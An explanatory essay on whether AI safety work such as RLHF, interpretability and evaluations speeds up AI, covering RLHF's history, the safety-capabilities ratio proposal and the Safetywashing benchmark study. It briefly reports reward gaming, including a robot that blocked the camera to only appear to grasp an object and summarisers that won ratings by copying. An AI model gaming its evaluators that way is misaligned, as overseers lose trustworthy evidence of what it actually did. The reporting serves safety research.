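# Does safety research speed up AI? The capability-externality objection from RLHF to evaluations

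## What the objection says and what it takes to judge it

The capability-externality objection is that some AI safety research can also make AI systems more capable, more useful or quicker to build, and that the harm from this side effect can outweigh the safety benefit.

The best-known case concerns the training method behind InstructGPT, the models that the AI company OpenAI made the default for software developers in January 2022. They followed instructions better than their predecessor, GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented them as the first use in a product of the company's alignment research, meaning work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. People hired by OpenAI to compare answers preferred those of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Ten months later OpenAI released ChatGPT,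 a chatbot trained in much the same way. By July 2026 ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users, according to internal company data reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Many other things contributed to those sales, but a method that researchers had built to make models do what people want had also made the models easier to sell.

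### Language models and the four techniques

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The network is made of simple, connected computing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the predictions improve. Developers do this in stages. In pretraining, the long and expensive stage, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

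Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and skills but does not train it to do what users ask. Given a question, the model may produce more questions, because questions on the internet often appear one after another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the research paper on InstructGPT, begins by noting that bigger models do not automatically follow a user's intent better. Developers therefore add fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on material chosen for a purpose. InstructGPT's fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining.

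Four kinds of safety work have drawn the objection most often. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then fine-tune the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through intermediate steps before answering. People can read those steps for signs of trouble, and producing them also helps the model solve harder problems. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and the ones at issue here mostly test for danger, such as an ability to help a novice build a weapon.

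### The argument in four premises

Applied to a single research project, the objection needs four claims.

1. The project raises general AI capability, or the speed at which capability grows.
2. The rise would not have come as soon without the project.
3. Faster progress in AI raises the risk of catastrophe.
4. The project's safety benefit is smaller than the risk it adds by speeding AI up.

Let *t* be the number of months by which a safety project brings very powerful AI forward, after allowing for others who would have done the same work later. Let *r* be the risk that each of those months adds, and *s* the risk that the project removes. The project does net harm when *r* × *t* is greater than *s*. For example, if each month of acceleration adds a tenth of a percentage point of risk and the project brings powerful AI forward by half a month, it has to remove more than a twentieth of a point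 to be worth doing. These numbers are invented, and real values for any of the three are hard to obtain. Someone who thinks *t* is close to zero can ignore the objection even for a project with modest benefits, while someone who accepts a sizeable *t* may still think *s* is larger than *r* × *t*.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) supplied much of the vocabulary for this objection in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and the ability to make sequences of decisions. A capability externality is an increase in these as a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. One of their examples is truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by being right more often, by stating its confidence more appropriately, or by honestly reporting what it internally represents as true. Being right more often is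 an increase in capability. The other two are closer to pure safety, and Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to concentrate on them. Their other example is closer to RLHF. Training a model on what users like, across a broad range of tasks, can amount to making it more intelligent, because users like smarter models.

Many researchers stop agreeing at the second premise. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, an online project proposal, gives what its author considers the best argument for not worrying, which is that somebody else will probably make the same advance anyway, likely within six months. The author mostly agrees, but thinks researchers should still give capability effects some thought. On that estimate, the research would bring that one advance forward by at most about six months. It could bring very powerful AI forward by far less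 if something else, such as a shortage of chips, is holding progress back. But if a rival would soon have produced the same method, it would soon have produced the safety benefit too. The replaceability argument therefore shrinks *s* along with *t*, and it helps the project only if it shrinks *t* by more.

The fourth premise also needs a baseline, because more capable models are in some respects safer without anyone trying to make them so. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of pretraining, which raises accuracy and also improves several measures of robustness. They therefore ask that safety research improve safety by more than would have happened "by default". Progress that meets this standard is called differential progress, and they propose that researchers check for it by measuring both safety and capability.

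### Where the idea comes from

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the activity that causes it, as factory smoke falls on the neighbours. The word suits the objection because a company that trains a more useful model collects the revenue, while any danger from faster AI falls on everyone, including people who never use the product. A research team that counts only its own results has no reason to subtract that danger. The comparison is imperfect because smoke is plainly bad for the neighbours, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves. In their account, a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage in malicious hands. Calling a capability gain an externality therefore does not establish that it is a cost, so the objection needs its third premise to show that.

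The idea behind the objection is older than language models. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a ban will probably not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance. But he thought people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

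Bostrom also considered developments that help attack and defence equally. He counted these as neutral for security unless countries "we identify as responsible" make them, in which case they are an advantage because they widen those countries' lead. An AI company might apply this exception to itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject that reasoning. They find it "highly dubious" that one well-meaning organisation could keep a large lead over the whole field, and doubt that racing for one would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety. They cite Bostrom's paper when they advise safety researchers to improve safety differentially, and an AI safety textbook now teaches the two ideas together in its chapter *Safety and General Capabilities*.

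### Is faster worse?

The usual case for the third premise is that safety research, law and public institutions all need time, and faster progress leaves them less of it. But Bostrom did not accept the premise in 2002. The section of *Existential Risks* that proposes differential development also recommends getting superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) early. He argued that humanity must face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that once it exists it could help with the other dangers.

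Bostrom (2026) has since quantified a version of this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, and superintelligent medicine would raise this to 1,400. If launching superintelligence today carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it lengthens the average remaining life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

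That figure compares launching now with never launching, whereas safety projects change the launch date. Bostrom's second model addresses timing. In it, the risk falls as safety work advances, while people continue to die of ordinary causes. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow. His figures also imply a rough threshold for waiting. Forty remaining years of life correspond to a death rate of 2.5% a year, so with a starting risk of 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points, or about a sixth of a point per month. If safety research lowers the risk more slowly than that, *r* is negative for people now alive, and a project that speeds up AI benefits them.

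The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, and he notes that his own 2003 work found that even very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they reduce existential risk. But counting future people does not necessarily favor delay. He cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, so faster economic growth can improve the odds of long-run survival even while raising near-term danger. Other writers add that leaving an easy improvement undone only leads to a jump later, which they call an overhang.

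Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by contrast, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI algorithms. On their view, almost any acceleration does grave harm. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's 2026 paper as a case for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's recommendation is more qualified. For many settings of his model, the best course is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. Under this plan, a safety project that sped up the capability would do harm mainly if it also shortened the pause.

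### Four routes from safety work to faster AI

Even if speeding up AI is harmful, a critic still has to show how a given project sped it up. A project could do this in at least four ways.

The most obvious way safety research could speed up AI is through a direct technical gain, where the safety method itself makes the model better. Researchers can test for this by training a model with and without the method and comparing the two, but they must decide what to measure. OpenAI's raters strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. Yet training on customers' tasks alone made the models worse at some academic language tests, a loss that OpenAI called an "alignment tax" and largely removed by mixing some of the original pretraining data back in. OpenAI also described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out. The gain was therefore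 large if judged by what a customer could get out of the model, but looks small if judged by what the network could do in principle.

A project can also produce an idea that others build on. The benefit then appears in someone else's model, possibly years later, and tests of the original system won't reveal it. Judging it requires historical evidence about who adopted the idea, what they did with it, and how close other groups were to having it themselves. Before InstructGPT, researchers had already produced two other models, FLAN and T0, by fine-tuning on academic tasks phrased as instructions. On requests from OpenAI's customers, the company's raters preferred InstructGPT's answers. Such near-substitutes suggest that the counterfactual speed-up was modest but not zero.

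Safety work may instead yield a tool that shortens development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between fine-tuning a model and testing it until the results meet their specifications. They can use a test built to find dangerous behaviour in that process, or a technique for seeing why a model fails. To estimate the time saved, one would want internal company records, such as which training decisions a tool changed and how many failed attempts it prevented. Outsiders seldom see these, and the same report notes that the public knows little about how developers build and evaluate their most advanced models.

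Finally, safety work can attract attention or investment. An impressive product or an alarming demonstration may persuade investors to spend more and rivals to hurry. Judging this requires knowing when budgets changed, and what the people who changed them knew and gave as their reasons. ChatGPT's user numbers are relevant, but they don't show how much RLHF contributed compared with larger models or a free, simple website. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a related worry, that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. Benchmark scores would not detect this, because it could happen without any gain in capability. Detecting it would require finding out why a company released a model when it did.

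## Training from human feedback, developed as safety work, 2015 to 2022

RLHF grew out of a difficulty with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. Someone has to write the rule that determines the reward, and the right rule is obvious for chess but not for many other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A programmer can write a rule that roughly captures the aim, but the robot will often learn to score well without doing what the programmer wanted. RLHF replaces the hand-written rule with one learned from people's judgements.

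### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers usually start by training a language model to imitate good answers that people have written to sample requests, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model then writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the best. Researchers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to be consistent when comparing answers than when scoring them.

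Next, developers train the reward model, a network that reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score, *r*. They fit it to people's choices using this formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. During fitting, the penalty for each human choice is −log P, where P is the chance the reward model assigned to the answer the person picked. If the model gave an answer a 73% chance and the person picked it, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picked the other answer, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to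 reduce these penalties.

Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score higher. No person needs to look at these answers, which makes the method affordable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a reward model to score two million practice answers. For some tasks, the reward model had learned from only 5,000 human choices.

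The danger is that the language model finds strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R = r − β × log(p / p₀)

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, *p₀* is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets how strict the penalty is. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable and preserves some variety. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write positive-sounding text, they relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent, because a sentiment score does not measure coherence.

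### The first experiments

Paul Christiano, who led much of this work at OpenAI, dates his first post on the subject to 2015. *Efficient feedback*, an undated essay on the explanatory website Arbital, sets out the central idea of training an evaluator to predict human ratings and using it to train a question-answering system in parallel. The essay gives safety as the motive, because some approaches to controlling AI need a lot of human feedback and the expense was holding up research on them. But it also lists drawbacks of plain imitation, including that a system trained to copy people won't learn to outperform them in areas it finds easy, so greater capability was already part of the method's appeal.

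Christiano says that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. When he joined OpenAI full-time that year, he considered using simulated feedback to prove them wrong. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

In the resulting paper, written with researchers at DeepMind, Christiano and colleagues trained software agents, not language models, to control simulated robots and play Atari games while hiding the score from them. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. On eight robot tasks, 700 choices brought the agents close to the level of agents trained on the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each, were more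 mixed. For instance, agents trained on human choices beat the usual method at a driving game but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, using about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time.

Where a score already existed, human feedback mostly let the agents catch up with ordinary reinforcement learning. The bigger practical gain was in tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily specify it. This extends what developers can train a system to do. The researchers presented it both as a way to serve complex human values and as a step towards using reinforcement learning on real-world tasks.

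The experiments also showed that the method rewards whatever looks good to the rater, which is a serious problem if the rater can't follow what the system is doing. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this case by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth.

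### Why its developers called it safety work

Christiano said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that by alignment he meant an AI "trying to do what you want it to do". By that definition, developing a method for conveying what people want is alignment research even if it also makes a better product. Christiano did not think RLHF would be enough. He expected it to run into trouble once the consequences of an AI's actions became hard to evaluate, and he worked on it partly to make research on fixes possible. Three proposals from 2018 were meant to help people judge work they could not judge alone.

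- In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of the current AI to answer, the AI learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the cycle repeats.
- In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which made the better case.
- In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants from feedback and then use those assistants to help them judge a more capable system.

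All three proposals need a way to train a system on judgements that are hard to obtain, which RLHF supplies. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, expected that many important uses of amplification would involve learning a reward function from the person and their AI helpers together. The third proposal's main source, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), has reward modelling in its title. The ideas also spread, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that many of the approaches it covers use the amplification framework.

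In 2018, though, there was little evidence that any of this would work. The amplification experiments used five toy computing problems, and a hand-written program replaced the person. *AI safety via debate* (2018) reports only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits and leaves debate in ordinary language to future work. Much of RLHF's safety value therefore depended on later research succeeding, while its usefulness for training did not.

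### From a failed prototype to a product

Christiano had wanted a language version from the start. In mid-2017 his colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype using LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time. The transformer, the design behind the GPT models, had not yet come out. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. This single failure is weak evidence, but it fits the view that feedback adds little until pretraining has produced a model capable enough for it to be useful.

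Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time, hoping to start with RLHF and then move on to debate. In 2018 he assembled a larger team to fine-tune language models. Christiano recalls that this meant building substantial infrastructure for large models while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2. Such infrastructure can serve product development as well as safety research, and comparing models before and after RLHF would not show the infrastructure's effect.

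The team's first result came in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network) to continue passages in a chosen style. After it was trained on 5,000 human choices, raters preferred its text to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarising was harder. With 60,000 choices, the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the source and skipping irrelevant openings. Raters preferred these summaries to ones people had written, possibly because copied sentences were quick to check for accuracy. But they did not prefer them to an article's first three sentences, so models could get high ratings with very little skill at summarising.

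After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and tried again. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained and monitored their raters more closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. For a 6.7-billion-parameter pair, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation. The long-term reason the researchers gave for the work was that AI's mistakes will probably become subtler and more dangerous as it takes on more important tasks.

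By then the method looked ready for use in products. Some of the team, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, began applying it to the models OpenAI sold. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, took over.

### InstructGPT

This work produced InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a team of about 40 contractors who supplied the human data. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 requests, which the first version was trained to imitate. For another 33,000 requests, they ranked between four and nine outputs each, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 customer requests without human labels. To counter the "alignment tax", the training objective included a third term that rewarded the model for continuing to predict its original pretraining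 text well.

GPT-3 and the largest InstructGPT model both had 175 billion parameters, and raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3's.

These preferences measure usefulness more than raw capability, because GPT-3 often did not respond to requests as instructions. When the researchers added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, the full-size InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. Imitating human-written answers accounts for some of the remaining advantage, but InstructGPT still won about 73% of comparisons with a same-size model trained only on such answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

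The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. Their main measure of alignment was how often raters preferred a model's answers, which is close to what a company would measure if it only wanted to sell more. That measure makes it hard to tell safety gains from commercial ones, a problem that recurs in the later argument over ChatGPT.

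InstructGPT's results on separate safety measures were less impressive. It made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where it should have used only the supplied text. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no less without that request, and far more when asked for toxic text. The researchers had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training. They wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

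### Exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides a cleaner test of raw capability. It compares GPT-4, InstructGPT's successor, before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections, from the law school admission test to sommelier theory. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Scores rose on 13 and fell on 15. Some of the changes were large, but many of the tests were short. On one mathematics contest, a rise from 20% to 32% meant three more correct answers out of 25.

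The exam prompts included worked examples with explanations, so even the untuned model could tell what kind of answer to give. The exams were therefore a fair test of what the network can do when prompted well, and RLHF added almost nothing to its performance. For the same reason, they left out most of what RLHF is for. OpenAI did not make the same comparison on written answers, because its method of collecting them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. Multiple-choice exams also do not test whether a model can carry out a long piece of work, where reliably following instructions may matter more.

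RLHF did not affect GPT-4's exam results, but it did change other things. Before RLHF, GPT-4 scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and afterwards it scored much better. But its calibration got worse. Its confidence in an answer had generally matched the chance that the answer was right, and after RLHF the match was much poorer. Hendrycks and Mazeika had listed this kind of accurate confidence among the ways to improve truthfulness that are closest to pure safety work.

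These results come from models that developers have long since surpassed. In 2026 developers still use human feedback to shape how models respond, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They are also finding ways to use that feedback more efficiently. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that needs much less human data because it updates the reward model and the language model continually as people make their choices.

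The GPT-4 comparison should not be generalized to all reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that training a base model on mathematics problems raised both the share it solved at the first attempt and the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts. The second increase indicates new ability, because training that only taught the model to pick out answers it could already produce should have changed that share little. The new ability was narrow, since scores on six general benchmarks outside mathematics stayed about the same.

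## A proposed test: measuring safety and capability together, 2022 to 2024

In June 2022, five months after OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety researchers measure how their own work affects capabilities. Researchers normally report how much a new safety method improves a safety score. Under the proposal, they would also report how it affects the model's general abilities, so that readers could tell whether a safety gain was a by-product of making the model smarter.

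### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea with three imaginary models plotted by their general capabilities and their score on a safety metric. Model A is the starting point. Improving only its safety score produces model B, while improving both its safety score and its general capabilities produces model C. C's overall safety is harder to judge than B's because extra capability can either help or harm.

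They ask researchers to measure two things. The first is how much a method improves its safety metric, such as accuracy on inputs that an attacker has designed to cause mistakes. The second is how the method affects a metric that tracks general capabilities, such as image classification accuracy or reward in Atari games. Together the two measurements show whether the method has improved what they loosely call the safety-capabilities ratio.

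They give no formula for this ratio, and they use it alongside two different standards. The weaker one requires only differential progress. The stricter one, which they recommend to more cautious researchers, requires research to leave general capabilities roughly unchanged. The two standards can favour different projects. Suppose one method removes ten units of risk and adds one by speeding up AI, while another removes one unit and adds none. The small project has the better ratio and is the only one to meet the stricter standard, but the large one leaves the world nine units safer instead of one. The objection depends on the difference between *s* and *r* × *t*, and a ratio can mislead whenever projects differ in size. Still, the stricter standard has a practical advantage, because a simple rule leaves researchers less room to overrate *s* and underrate *t*. They may do both because they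 want to believe that their work is worthwhile and their employers often want better products.

### Anomaly detection on ImageNet

The worked example is anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike a model's training data. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image classifiers. A good detector gives strange images higher anomaly scores than ordinary ones. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen strange image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%.

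Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the ImageNet accuracy of various models against their AUROC for anomaly detection. More accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher could raise the safety score by building a better classifier. But the trend line reaches an AUROC of only about 88% at 100% accuracy. If the trend held, a classifier that never mislabelled an ordinary photograph would still rank about one in eight pairs of anomalous and ordinary images in the wrong order. Extending the line that far is risky because the trend could bend, but it suggests that better classifiers alone will not solve the problem.

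Going beyond 88% would take methods that lift a model above the trend line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of accuracy normally brings half a point of AUROC. A method that adds two points of accuracy would then add one point of AUROC just by following the trend. If it adds three, the extra two are differential progress. The plot included methods that improved anomaly detection with little effect on accuracy, so this kind of progress is possible.

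The test works well here because accuracy on ImageNet is a widely accepted stand-in for general ability in image models. Researchers disagree much more about which stand-in to use for language models, and the choice can determine the result.

### Which research passes

By these standards, Hendrycks and Mazeika favour the calibration and honesty parts of truthfulness and are wary of training models on users' preferences, since users prefer smarter models. Companies had long used human feedback to improve search, advertising, recommendations and translation, and Hendrycks and Mazeika see its use in training language models to summarise, answer questions and write code as a continuation of that work. They suggest modelling lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, instead of preferences. That would avoid much of the side effect on capabilities, but it would not replace RLHF, because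 a model can represent the value of friendship well and still fail to do what a user asks.

In a related online series, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks applies the same thinking to several research areas. Training models to avoid gaining unnecessary power should reduce their capabilities, because it closes off some of their options. Work on honesty can mostly avoid capability gains, though a lie detector might uncover knowledge hidden in a model and help people draw out more advanced abilities. AI systems for moral philosophy are acceptable if researchers keep to that subject, but general truth-finding systems would have very large externalities. These are forecasts, and according to the series, nobody was yet doing the moral philosophy research.

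Whether RLHF passes the test depends on how capability is measured. It would pass even the strict standard on GPT-4's exam scores, which it barely changed, but would fail on the preferences of OpenAI's raters. Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers. Its list of general capabilities includes reasoning and planning, but also helpfulness and "executing clear instructions". RLHF advances general capabilities almost by definition if following instructions counts as one, and no experiment can settle whether it should.

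### Objections to the proposal

Some researchers argue that they need to advance capabilities to study the safety problems of more advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems require no such advance, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to produce better models. When others are about to make the advance anyway, waiting delays the research only briefly, but a safety team that made the advance first would also do little harm, because it would speed AI up only slightly. Their answer is more convincing for advances that would otherwise take years, because a safety team could then speed AI up considerably, and waiting would postpone the danger along with the research.

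They responded to the worry about a false sense of security by saying that many companies had no credible safety effort at all, citing Google Brain, which then had no safety research team. They advised the field to guard against the problem in future. This answer was reasonable in 2022, but it weakens as companies build safety teams whose work can reassure people.

### What a before-and-after comparison misses

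The two measurements cover only direct technical gains, so they miss safety work that speeds up AI through borrowed ideas, development tools or investment. The X-Risk Sheet partly makes up for this with a question that has authors name a way their work could hasten general capabilities or catastrophic risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in a sheet for a paper on detecting trojans, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. They suggest that reliable detection could make armed forces trust AI more and so encourage AI weapons, but they judge that the benefit outweighs this risk. The question is a good prompt, but authors are assessing their own work and need not give any figures.

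Supporters of the test accept that even a pure safety gain could speed up AI, because companies are more likely to deploy systems that people regard as safe. But they consider this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They also argue that if every such effect were a reason for concern, even talking about AI's dangers would be a problem, because it might attract investors.

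The second point is a good reason not to reject a project just because it has some commercial benefit, but it does not show that the benefit is small. The claim about size comes without an estimate, and direct capability work is a generous comparison, because a project can speed up AI far less than that and still do net harm if it does little for safety. The size of the effect probably depends on what keeps customers away. Few customers choose a chatbot for its resistance to trojans, but a method that stopped models from confidently stating falsehoods would remove a major obstacle to using them in medicine or law, even if it did not improve their reasoning. "Very small" therefore seems plausible for narrow protections but doubtful for work that makes models obedient or reliable.

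Researchers who do measure both safety and capability may instead worry that a safety method will make models less capable. *SEDATE* (2026) describes a safety method that intervenes on a core set of a model's neurons. It tested seven models on five capability benchmarks, including school mathematics and reading comprehension, to check that the method had not made them less useful. The same results could also show a capability gain, but a team checking for losses has little reason to treat a gain as a problem.

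### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues shifted the focus from methods to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Both people who wrote the 2022 proposal also worked on this paper. If scores on a safety benchmark mostly rise with general capabilities, a company can train a bigger model and present the higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

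To find out which benchmarks are open to it, they first needed a single measure of capability. They took 12 capability benchmarks, covering such things as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and collected the scores of 26 chat models. They did the same separately for 27 base models, which have had pretraining but no fine-tuning for conversation. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that one with widely spread scores would not dominate. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the scores along which the models differ most:

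capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each *z* is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight, which is the same for every model. This one number explained 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks for chat models and 78.3% for base models. Among chat models it ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Among base models its correlation with the computing power used in training was 96.5%.

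They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. This compares how two measures rank the models. It is 100% if the rankings are the same and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. With four models, swapping one neighbouring pair in one of two identical rankings lowers it to 80%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models, including the highest and lowest correlations. A higher score on a safety benchmark always means a safer model.

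| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (dialogue) | Recognising made-up statements | 89.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 62.1% |
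| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88.6% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The strong negative result for WMDP is unsurprising, since a model that knows more in general also knows more about biology, chemistry and computer security. It shows how a model can score higher on several safety benchmarks while becoming more dangerous. Results on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the two benchmarks that measure how much people like a model's answers, support the 2022 conclusion that users prefer smarter models.

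These results bear mainly on *s*, the safety benefit. If a property improves whenever models become more capable, much of the improvement will come without any safety research, and work on it achieves less than it seems to. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) follows this logic in recommending that safety researchers concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow and leave the others to capabilities researchers. The correlation doesn't estimate *t*, how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of work on such a property.

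### Why a correlation across models does not convict a method

A safety benchmark can correlate with capability across many models even if a particular method improves only the safety score. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but teaching children to read does not affect their shoe size. The multiple-choice version of the safety benchmark TruthfulQA has a correlation of 81.2% with capability across chat models, yet RLHF raised GPT-4's TruthfulQA score considerably while its exam average barely changed.

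Ren and colleagues come close to this point in their discussion of calibration. One common measure, the Brier score, is in its simplest form the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It breaks down into two parts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always 80% confident but is right 95% of the time is less well calibrated, yet it has a better Brier score, 0.07, because it makes fewer mistakes. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across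 chat models, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first part.

They note that the Brier score may still isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. They considered recommending such comparisons as a general rule but thought people would ignore it. Early research on image models' robustness to corrupted pictures had used measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from such measures. They instead prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design. Such benchmarks may protect better against misleading advertising, but finding out whether a particular method makes models more capable still requires testing the same model with and without it.

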